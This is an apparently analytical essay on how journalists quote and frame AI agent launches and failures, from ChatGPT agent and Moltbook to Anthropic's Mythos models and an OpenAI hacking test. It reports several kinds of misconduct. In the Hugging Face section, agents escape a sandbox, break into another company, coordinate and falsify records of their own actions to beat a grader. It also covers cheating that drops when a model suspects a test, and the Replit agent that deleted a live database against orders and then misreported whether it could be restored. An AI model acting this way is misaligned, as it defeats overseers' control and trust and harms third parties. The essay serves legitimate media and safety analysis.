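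A reporter with a few free hours could try the product, but would probably learn little about its dangers. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 200. The chance that a reporter who gives it 20 tasks sees no serious mistake is:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

A short trial can show a reporter whether an agent is slow or clumsy, but nine reporters in ten would find nothing else wrong, and a prompt injection would not appear unless somebody set one up. To learn about rarer failures, the reporter has to ask someone who has run thousands of tests, and on launch day that is usually the developer.

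Developers also choose who gets early access, so a reporter who wants a user's opinion on the first day has to choose among people the company selected. Willison had a few days with OpenAI's Codex app before its release in February 2026, and TechCrunch noted that Fable 5.2 had been available to "select parties" for some time. Anthropic's launch statement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that testers found the models communicated more clearly than earlier versions, and the testers may well be right.

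### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI called Operator a research preview and published many caveats with it. TechCrunch's launch report included the company's admission that Operator could not yet reliably handle complicated jobs such as making detailed slideshows. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* then used the agent for about a week and concluded, in early February, that it was usually more trouble than it was worth.

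Those caveats were about competence. OpenAI had also published caveats about danger, such as the one prompt injection that its model failed to recognise in testing, but a reporter would need a paragraph to explain that to most readers. Anyone can understand that an agent is bad at slideshows. Launch reports may therefore make a new agent sound incompetent more often than unsafe, even when the developer has admitted to both problems.

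The warnings were more prominent when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with research tools and could work on its own computer. Sam Altman wrote on X that he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental". He advised against using it for anything important, or with a lot of personal information, until OpenAI had studied it in real use, and recommended giving it only the access each task required. He considered it reasonable to let the agent see a calendar to arrange a dinner, but riskier to tell it to deal with the night's emails without asking questions, because a malicious email might trick it into leaking data.

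Although Altman was selling the product, his post contains most of what a cautious reader would want to know. The impression it gives in the press depends heavily on which words are quoted. An advertisement could use "cutting edge" and an exposé could use "experimental", but both would leave out his practical advice, which takes several sentences. Isa Fulford, who helped lead the project at OpenAI, made a remark that is easier to quote when she told The Verge that even a half-hour wait for the agent was a big speed-up compared with doing the task by hand.

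Fortune dropped the hedge from another of OpenAI's warnings in a headline. OpenAI had decided to treat the agent as highly capable in biology and to switch on extra safeguards. It described this as a precaution, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm but couldn't rule it out. In Fortune's headline, OpenAI was warning that the agent had the ability to aid the development of bioweapons.

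### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Peter Steinberger, an individual programmer with no press office, created OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. He began publishing the code on 25 November 2025 and renamed the project twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. By 30 January, according to Willison, more than 114,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it (roughly, bookmarked it publicly). Two weeks later the figure was 196,000.

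The documentation warned users that no setup was perfectly secure, which was probably blunter than a company's documentation would have been. Most of the early publicity came from enthusiasts posting about what their assistants had done, and few of them repeated the warning.

In late January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where AI agents wrote the posts and people were only supposed to read them. To join, an owner told an agent to install a set of instructions. The agent then returned to the site every few hours to read, post and fetch further instructions. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw.

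Many posts were practical. In a forum called "What I Learned Today", one bot explained how it had built a way to control an Android phone at its creator's request. Other bots wondered whether they were conscious, complained that humans were taking screenshots of them, or contributed to a mock religion called Crustafarianism, named after the project's lobster emblem. The posts people most often shared as signs of a conspiracy were about secrecy. In one, a bot appeared to propose private spaces where neither the server nor any human could read what agents wrote to each other.

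A screenshot of a post attributed to an AI agent is a quotation from an unknown author. A language model may have produced the text with little guidance, its owner may have told it to write about secrecy, or a person posing as a bot may have posted it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, investigated three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

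The security company Wiz soon reported that the site could not check whether a poster was an AI. Wiz also found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 per person. News reports that gave only the number of agents made the gathering look much bigger, and much more independent of people, than it was.

#### Karpathy's two reactions

The most influential human comment came from Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder who had said three months earlier that agents were a decade away. On 30 January he shared a post about private spaces for agents and called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" is the point at which AI begins to improve so fast that people can no longer keep up. "Adjacent" places Moltbook near a takeoff rather than in one, "sci-fi" suggests a resemblance to fiction, and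 "recently" limits the comparison. But these hedges are easy to miss after "genuinely the most incredible".

Within about a day, after people accused him of hype, Karpathy posted a longer assessment. He called the site a "dumpster fire", full of spam, scams and posts that people had prompted or faked. He told readers not to run the software on their own computers, and said he was scared even when he ran it on an isolated machine. He didn't know whether anything like a coordinated machine uprising was coming, but he was sure that the result was already a security mess. He still thought that large networks of agents would matter, and noted that nobody had connected so many capable ones before.

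News reports widely quoted the first post because it was short, came from a famous researcher, and suited an article about bots plotting in secret. The follow-up was harder to use because it mixed criticism with enthusiasm, and quoting only "dumpster fire" would have misrepresented Karpathy almost as badly as quoting only the first post. He held the same position three weeks later, when he wrote in a post excerpted by Willison that he was "a bit sus'd to run OpenClaw specifically" but considered this type of agent an "awesome, exciting new layer of the AI stack".

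Karpathy had no known financial interest in OpenClaw or Moltbook, which made him a better source than an executive. But he still shared a screenshot that may have been someone else's advertisement. Reporters who quoted his reaction relied on his judgment of the site, and in the first hours Karpathy had not checked where the post came from.

#### "Complete slop"

Cade Metz's article in the *New York Times*, *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, was more sceptical than its headline. It reported that some observers took the bots' chatter as real evidence of a plot, but it also included Willison's explanation that chatbots learn from huge collections of text, including dystopian novels, and so tend to write like the machines in those novels. Willison's email to Metz had already changed one word of the passage. In the interview, Willison said "Most of it is complete slop",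 meaning worthless machine-made text, and described bots playing out "science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data".

The quotation kept its one hedge, "most of it", and Willison wrote on his blog that he was happy it had got in. Three days earlier, he had published a post titled *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The two opinions are compatible, since a place can be fascinating and full of rubbish, but someone who read only the quotation would get a very different impression of his view from someone who read only the post.

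The article did report more of his view. He saw the bots as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful within a few months and that people really wanted such assistants. He also thought the systems still did many things their users didn't want, and that someone could coax them into malicious behaviour because they take instructions in plain English. Metz paraphrased all of this and quoted the dismissal directly.

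If Gibson and Zillmann's finding holds for news of this kind, readers would have leaned towards the quoted half, especially as the other half was paraphrased, and this would have affected their sense of risk. The passage was accurate and fuller than most, but its most memorable words, "complete slop", were about whether the bots were conspiring. They have no bearing on the more likely danger, that an assistant with access to somebody's email will obey a stranger.

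Who stood to gain most from OpenClaw changed quickly. In February, Kris Marszalek, who had bought the web address AI.com for $70 million, promoted his product as the first "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw". Willison thought it looked like vaporware, because visitors to the site could only reserve a name. By 15 February, Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. A reporter who reuses one of his January remarks would have to tell readers that he was an independent programmer when he made it and now works for one of the largest companies in the field.

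### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations it has approved. The company's statement opened with achievements, including two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. Its later sections included safety and alignment.

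The two news agency reports contain no direct quotations. *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, attributes four statements to the company and cites no outsiders. Its only reference to risk is that access to Mythos is restricted. *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*, an AFP report published by Kitson (2026), repeats without attribution the company's reasoning that Fable's safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Launch coverage can therefore rely entirely on the developer's statements without quoting them directly.

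The wording of one modest claim by Anthropic changed as news outlets reported it. Anthropic wrote that the models "generate outputs up to 30% faster" than their predecessors. Reuters kept both the upper limit and the meaning. AFP kept "up to" but wrote that the models "perform" faster, particularly on complex tasks such as coding, which suggests that they complete tasks faster rather than just produce text faster. Slashdot dropped "up to" and wrote of "30% faster responses". The copy of AFP's report on Kitson's site also left out the word "less" when giving the price, describing the models as "costing 20%" instead of 20% less.

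A change in meaning would matter more in a safety claim than in a claim about a model's speed, and TechCrunch's report, which Slashdot reproduced at length, contains an example. TechCrunch wrote that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 "does not have the ability to act covertly against its user". It then quoted the system card, the technical document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests. According to the card, the model had "stronger covert capabilities than prior Claude models" on several evaluations, especially when a monitor could not see its reasoning. Anthropic nevertheless believed that the model's "low levels of absolute performance" supported the claim that people would detect harmful actions when the stakes were high.

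The paraphrase is much firmer than the sentences quoted to support it. Anthropic describes the model as better at hiding things than earlier ones but still bad at it, while the paraphrase says it cannot hide things. The direct quotation let readers see the difference, provided they read on and could follow the jargon.

TechCrunch quoted a second warning from Anthropic in full. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in both models' outputs than in those of Anthropic's other recent models. The company wrote that this "challenges our ability to assess" what the models would do outside tests, and it expected the problem to grow. This is a serious admission, because good behavior prompted by detecting a test reveals little about what a model will do elsewhere.

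On 12 November, cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives a figure for a related measure. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

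In an experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. It did so in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment covered only one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier post, and Fable 5.2 cheated less than its rivals across a wider set of tests. Still, the result supports Anthropic's warning, though it came two days too late for the launch reports. In the post's original title, peralice called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but withdrew the phrase after a reader's comment.

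TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* opened its headline with quoted praise but did not name the speaker there, so people who read only the headline could not tell whether the praise came from a customer, a tester or an Anthropic employee. In *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that the models had a history of "going rogue in testing". The phrase was the reporter's own, and the article gave no source for it and did not explain what the models had done.

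| Launch | Statement | Speaker and stake | Hedge in the original | In print | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | It can't do some complex tasks | OpenAI, the seller | "Not yet reliably" | Kept by TechCrunch | Main text |
| ChatGPT agent | It might help to make bioweapons | OpenAI, the seller | A precaution without definitive evidence | Lost at Fortune | Headline |
| Moltbook | "Most of it is complete slop" | Willison, not involved in the product | "Most of it" | Kept by the *New York Times* | Main text, before his paraphrased warning |
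| Fable 5.2 | Faster output | Anthropic, the seller | "Up to 30%" | Kept in the Dunya News copy of Reuters, lost at Slashdot | Fourth paragraph; first sentence |
| Mythos 5.2 | It is poor at covert action | Anthropic, the seller | "We believe", "low levels" | Kept in TechCrunch's quotation, lost in its paraphrase | Main text |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Like working with a senior engineer | Not named in the headline | "Feels like" | Kept by TechRadar | Headline |

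### Do company quotations advertise?

Critics of technology journalism complain that a company's statement in a news report is free advertising, and more persuasive than paid advertising because a reporter seems to vouch for it. The Fable 5.2 coverage gives them a good deal of support. The Reuters report takes its account of the product's purpose, speed, price and availability entirely from the seller, and TechRadar's headline reads like an advertisement.

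The complaint is weaker when reporters tell readers what the speaker stands to gain. AFP mentioned in its first sentence that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and nine of the report's fourteen paragraphs dealt with money and politics, including a slowdown in sales growth and a quarterly operating loss of $567 million. TechCrunch covered the launch alongside an outside assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The two reports did not read like advertising, although they quoted no critics of the models.

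Moltbook doesn't fit this complaint well, because the enthusiasm that made it famous came largely from people with nothing to sell. Leaving companies out of an article would not have kept out the promotion, since unpaid praise can still be worth money to somebody. When shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers, jumped in February, the *Telegraph* credited social media talk about running OpenClaw on its machines. Reuters also pointed to a purchase of shares by the chief executive, and reported that two traders thought the cause was unclear.

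### Do company warnings advertise too?

The opposite complaint is that a company's warnings about its product also promote it, since only a powerful system could be so dangerous. In February 2019, some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

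Anthropic followed a similar course in 2026, over a much shorter period. In April, it gave a few organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the restrictions became news. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described "months of headlines that teased a large language model with extraordinary capabilities". In June, the company released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had released a public version less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. A caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) said that the company had first thought the model too dangerous to release.

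Anthropic's June statement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), shows why people are suspicious. Anthropic warned that without safeguards Fable's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", then boasted in the next paragraph that Mythos had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Both passages describe the same ability, and a customer could read either as a reason to buy.

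But Anthropic also admitted in the statement that the safeguards, which triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, would sometimes catch harmless requests and hand them to a weaker model. Customers could check this defect themselves. Axios was fairly careful with the safety claim, changing Anthropic's "safe for general use" to "safer", but it also wrote that the safeguards "prevent" ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, a stronger claim than Anthropic had made.

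The restrictions also cost Anthropic two months of general sales, unless it lacked the computing power to serve more customers anyway. Days after the June launch, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic withdrew both models, and the controls lasted for weeks. Nothing in AFP's account connects the order to the company's own warnings. Even so, a firm that talks up its product's danger for publicity risks a government believing the warnings and restricting the product.

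Together, the two complaints leave a developer with nothing acceptable to say, because praise and warnings both count as advertising and silence would count as concealment. Complaints that apply to every possible statement can't help a reporter choose between statements. Guessing at motives doesn't help much either, because a warning can be sincere, true and good for business at once.

A more useful test of a warning is what readers could do with it. Altman's advice about email passes easily because it describes a way the agent can fail, tells users how to reduce the risk, and discourages some of them from using the product for the tasks that would make it most valuable. Anthropic's admission about its tests also passes, because outsiders could look for the problem, and one of them found signs of it within two days. Doubts about a company's safety tests seem unlikely to attract investors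 a week before it hopes to sell them shares, although a model that notices when it is being tested does sound clever. The warning that a model "could be misused to cause serious damage" does much worse, because it gives ordinary users nothing to check or avoid and conveys mainly that the model is powerful.

OpenClaw's documentation is the clearest exception to the complaint that alarm about AI is advertising, since Steinberger was giving the software away when he told people that no setup was perfectly secure. The strongest support for the complaint comes from Moltbook. If Stewart traced the screenshots correctly, some of the most frightening posts about machines communicating in secret helped to market apps for doing that, and the people who shared them thought a bot had written them.

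## How agent failures are quoted, including the agents' own words

When an agent fails, reporters depend on its developer even more than they do at a launch. The developer usually holds the only full record of what happened, and may be held responsible for the damage. Reporters also gain an unusual source, because agents generate text about their own actions that anyone can quote.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

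In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a particular weakness and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had broken in. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. It had also disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

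According to the introduction to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July agents began exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the public internet through it. There they found login credentials belonging to users of the AI repository Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

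OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

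The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon worked out how to generate the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat.

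These agents actually attacked somebody, unlike the "rogue" drone of 2023. Debate over the coverage has mostly been about how to describe what they did.

### How "rogue" reached the headlines

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had "identified and chained vulnerabilities", and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". It did not use the words "rogue" or "escape". In the sentence that made the models sound most human, it described them as "hyperfocused" on the test and "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

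Reuters' version, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026), was more dramatic. It attributed "went rogue" to the company in both the headline and the first sentence, and the headline put quotation marks only around "unprecedented". This follows newsroom convention, in which words outside quotation marks are the reporter's. But many readers of the headline will assume that OpenAI used the phrase "went rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, printed the same paraphrase just above Sam Altman's own words: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models."

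Other newspapers then added quotation marks. Pakistan's *Express Tribune* printed the same story on 23 July under the headline *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (Reuters, 2026). Satter had attributed to OpenAI the claim that the agent "managed to escape containment", but the *Tribune* stated as fact that it had "escaped containment". In Kenya, Eastleigh Voice's headline *OpenAI admits its AI models 'went rogue'* combined the quotation marks with "admits", which suggests a confession. Headline writers use quotation marks both to quote a speaker and to distance themselves from a word, and readers cannot tell which is meant.

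The quotation marks and the attribution soon disappeared. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, excerpts a later Reuters story in which the reporters wrote of "the rogue agent that began escaping on July 9" in their own voice, so the word no longer looked like anyone's interpretation.

The Associated Press did something similar in a single story, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, in which Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) wrote that the company "blamed rogue AI models". The only quoted phrase in their headline, "warning shot", came from observers. Sherman (2026) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that OpenAI had "announced" that its models had gone rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport collected more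 examples, including a line in The Hill that OpenAI had "revealed" the same thing and an AP remark that the director of *The Terminator* "did warn us".

Other reports framed the incident differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that "software in testing" had breached security controls. *Time*'s headline, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), made the company the subject. Fortune (2026) quoted the "hyperfocused" sentence in full, so readers could judge OpenAI's wording for themselves. Axios used a restrained headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and kept the company's phrases in quotation marks. Two days later, though, Axios wrote in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that the models had "decided on their own to break out". Engadget's headline, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026), made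 a similar claim.

Outside experts supplied the most vivid language. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Reuters that today's models were like "the world's cleverest octopus escape artists", and spoke of an AI that "pulls another Houdini". Matt Suiche, an engineer at a company that sells AI security agents, said more plainly that his agents already produced results like these, and added, "We don't even have to use the latest models." His statement is probably more important for judging the danger, because it implies that many people could carry out such attacks, but it is less memorable than the octopus comparison and came at the very end of Satter's story.

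Hugging Face, the victim, also had an interest in how the story was told. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the company benefits when people favour open models, which anyone can download. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared commentary crediting a Chinese open model with a "heroic stand" against the attackers. According to the blog, the model only helped analyse the records afterwards. OpenAI's statement, however, credits Hugging Face's security team and agents with stopping the activity. Calling a model "heroic" makes it a character in a drama as much as calling it "rogue" does, but critics complained much less about "heroic".

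### The case against the word

On 23 September 2026, the AP Stylebook posted on X that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand", and told writers to avoid language that gives them human characteristics. This was a reminder of an existing rule, as Meir had announced similar advice in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* in August 2023. The rule was almost three years old when the AP published its own story about models that "broke free".

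*AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reported in May that the AP Stylebook's new entry on AI agents describes them as systems designed to "act autonomously" for a person or institution, so an AP reporter may write that an agent acted, but not that it wanted to. The entry also tells writers to explain what the system is used for.

Anika Collier Navaroli defended the rule in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She argues mainly that when companies describe software as if it were a person, they draw attention away from flaws that people designed into it, and that journalists who borrow the language make this worse. She repeats the AP's advice to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

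She also compares the agents to a young relative who got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the password had worked on an earlier holiday. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". The comparison effectively makes the incident sound less dramatic, but it is an odd way to show that machines have no wants, since the child plainly wanted to play a game. In this case, too, "rogue" seems to have come from the press rather than OpenAI's statement, although OpenAI did use "hyperfocused".

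In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that the word "rogue" makes good clickbait and obscures more important issues. He still thinks the danger is real. The article describes an agent that, during testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. It also covers researchers' calls to slow AI development.

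In *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026), Eoin Higgins argues that "rogue" means independently deciding to do something forbidden, and that calling agents rogue lets companies avoid blame. He was writing mainly about later incidents, in which OpenAI's agents used hacking techniques on Australian and American government sites while gathering data. He argues that OpenAI could have forbidden this but apparently had not.

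His evidence for the last point is thin, since it is largely a post in which Altman mentioned a review of the agents' "use of internet access", which reveals little about their instructions. The argument also fails for Hugging Face, where, according to OpenAI, the agents "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet". METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

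Higgins makes a stronger point about OpenAI's grammar. In September, the company wrote that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The agents are the subject of that sentence, and OpenAI appears only in the word "our". In May, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) had warned that human terms can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. OpenAI admits in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Readers who learn only that the models went rogue are unlikely to ask who missed those signals.

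### What mechanical wording leaves out

Some objections to the AP's rule came from people who work at AI companies and so have a stake in it. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes three of them. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI thought it obvious that AI systems think. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review could describe a fictional robot as mourning and loving, and argued that people use mental language all the time "without literal commitment".

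Rozenshtein has a point that the AP could have told reporters not to assert that machines have feelings without itself asserting that machines don't think, which philosophers still dispute. Shevlin is right about everyday speech, since nobody who says that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris is making a claim about its mind. Reports of new dangers are harder, because readers may not know which words to take literally.

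The more practical objection is that the events are hard to describe without such language. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raised it in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), saying that earlier models had cheated like students looking at an answer sheet, but that this was more like a whole class secretly planning to break into the teacher's office.

METR's findings support him. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and sometimes succeeded. Nobody at OpenAI had written this plan, but "software breached security controls" could also describe a virus, which carries out steps that somebody wrote in advance.

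Axios quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth as arguing that agents merely follow their code, much as water "finds its way down a slope". The comparison is a fair warning against imagining malice, but agents, unlike water, can divide up work and alter the record of what they have done. A security team that relied on the comparison would prepare for the wrong thing.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that laboratories are responsible for what their models do but don't fully control them. This seems right, and it addresses two valid criticisms, that the word "rogue" hides the company's choices and that mechanical language can hide how the agents behaved.

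| Wording | What it conveys | What it leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Models "went rogue" | The agents went beyond their tasks | Suggests revolt, although they were still trying to pass OpenAI's test |
| Models "decided on their own to break out" | Nobody told them to leave the sandbox | Leaves out that OpenAI had disabled safeguards |
| "Software in testing" breached controls | The event began as a company's test | Leaves out the cooperation and the falsified records |
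| "How OpenAI Lost Control" | Containment was the company's job | Leaves out what the agents did |

A reporter can avoid most of these problems by describing each party's actions with verbs that the evidence supports. For example, a reporter could write, "OpenAI ran a hacking test with some safeguards off, and about 700 of its agents broke into another company while looking for a way to cheat." That sentence describes the company's choice and the agents' actions without claiming that there was a rebellion.

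Claims about why an agent did something need more care than claims about what it did, even in sober prose. OpenAI's first statement implied that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, so the *Inquirer* wrote that they did it "to obtain answers". Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents were mostly after information about the grader, which means the early reports probably gave the wrong reason for the break-in, though they were right that it happened.

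### Whether the wording changes readers' minds

The critics also claim that human terms lead readers to shift blame from the company to the machine. Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor tested part of this claim in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). Participants read a short story in which a system called "Dr. AI" gave dangerous health advice. One version presented the AI as an agent that did things, and the other as an instrument. People with little experience of AI held the system more responsible in the first version (p = 0.032). The wording made no reliable difference among experienced users.

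That supports half of Higgins' argument. Blaming the machine more is not the same as blaming the company less, because readers can blame both.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues found a clearer shift of responsibility between people in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), a study based on a portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,000. When the researchers described the AI as an agent instead of a tool, participants gave the human artist less responsibility. The artist was a user of the system, so he more closely resembles someone who runs an agent at home than the company that built it.

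Wording seems to matter less for trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written either in human terms or without them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, and the kind of product made more difference than the wording.

Human features can even be reassuring. In a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, 100 people used a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more than others trusted an equally capable car without them, and blamed it less for a crash that another driver caused. The researchers varied the car, not a news report about it, but the result suggests that the effect depends on which human trait people have in mind. A friendly voice, for example, is unlikely to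 affect fear in the same way as a criminal streak.

In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, Davis argues that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can make them seem more threatening than they are. That is plausible for words like "rogue". But none of these four experiments measured how dangerous readers thought an agent was after reading a news story about it, and nobody seems to have compared "went rogue" with "bypassed its controls".

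### Quoting an agent's reasoning

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) quoted one outsider's list of questions for the company, including "How did it rationalize its behavior?" METR could partly address such questions because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' chain of thought, the text of intermediate reasoning that models generate before they act.

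METR printed exact excerpts of this text and put paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning was uncertain. The distinction mattered because OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty exact excerpts in the public report, while METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

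One verbatim excerpt begins "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR introduced it as expressing "great excitement", so even careful investigators slip into emotional language. The excerpt is good evidence that the agent had found the board and that the discovery was part of its reasoning, but poor evidence that the agent was excited, since a model trained on human writing will have seen many people greet a discovery this way.

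Agents' words sound stranger in shorter excerpts. Axios printed two words from an agent's log, "Sacrifice rational", after explaining that agents had been "giving themselves up for the group". On its own, the phrase suggests martyrdom. METR's account is milder. Some agents risked failing their own test by running experiments to gather information for the rest, so they probably stood to lose a passing grade.

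The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold the events as a history of rising and falling "civilizations", with phrases such as "Brave comrades". The MIT economist Christian Catalini objected that this hid the real cause, which was training, and said, "There's no evil intent." Patel's version is memorable and could teach a reader that the agents cooperated, but the comradeship is a literary addition, and the logs are mostly about a grader.

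### The Replit "confession"

The best-known quotation from an agent dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

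When Lemkin challenged the agent, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". He posted screenshots, and news sites put both phrases in their headlines as if they were a confession. The idea that agents panic was still in the news in October 2026, when IBTimes UK published *'You Should Be Nice to AI'*. Its headline warned that rude treatment could make agents "panic", though the subheading stated that there is no convincing evidence that AI systems feel distress.

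In its confession, the agent said it had deleted the data during a freeze, which was true and which Lemkin could check in the database. It also offered panic as an explanation, but nobody could verify that from the confession alone.

Such explanations give readers good reason for doubt. Lemkin accused the agent of a serious mistake when questioning it. People who answer such accusations often write that they panicked, so a language model is likely to produce the same words. When journalists quote the answer in a headline without the question, the apology also looks spontaneous, an effect Haapanen described in interviews with humans.

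The explanation also came after the event, and a model may not be able to report how it reached an earlier output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. It used two parallel processes, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it wrongly said it had carried the one, the method taught in school textbooks.

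Replit's agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier version. This claim was easier to test, and when Lemkin tried the rollback, it worked. Reporters who learn that a human witness was wrong about a plain fact will usually be more cautious about the witness's account of their motives, and they should be equally cautious about the agent's account of its own.

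### What logs can show

A log records which command removed the data, when it ran and whose permissions it used. It may also show what the agent had received just before, such as an error message or an empty result. Engineers can also find out whether the live data had any protection stronger than an instruction in a chat window. In Lemkin's case, it had none. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. His statement made a less striking headline than the agent's "I panicked", but other users could learn from it which safeguard had been missing.

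To identify a cause, engineers can recreate the situation in a copy of the system and change one thing at a time. If an agent deletes the database in 12 of 100 runs where it receives an empty result, but in only 1 of 100 runs where it receives a normal result, that is evidence that empty results help to trigger the deletion, regardless of what the agent writes about its feelings. A chain of thought from before the action can suggest what to change first.

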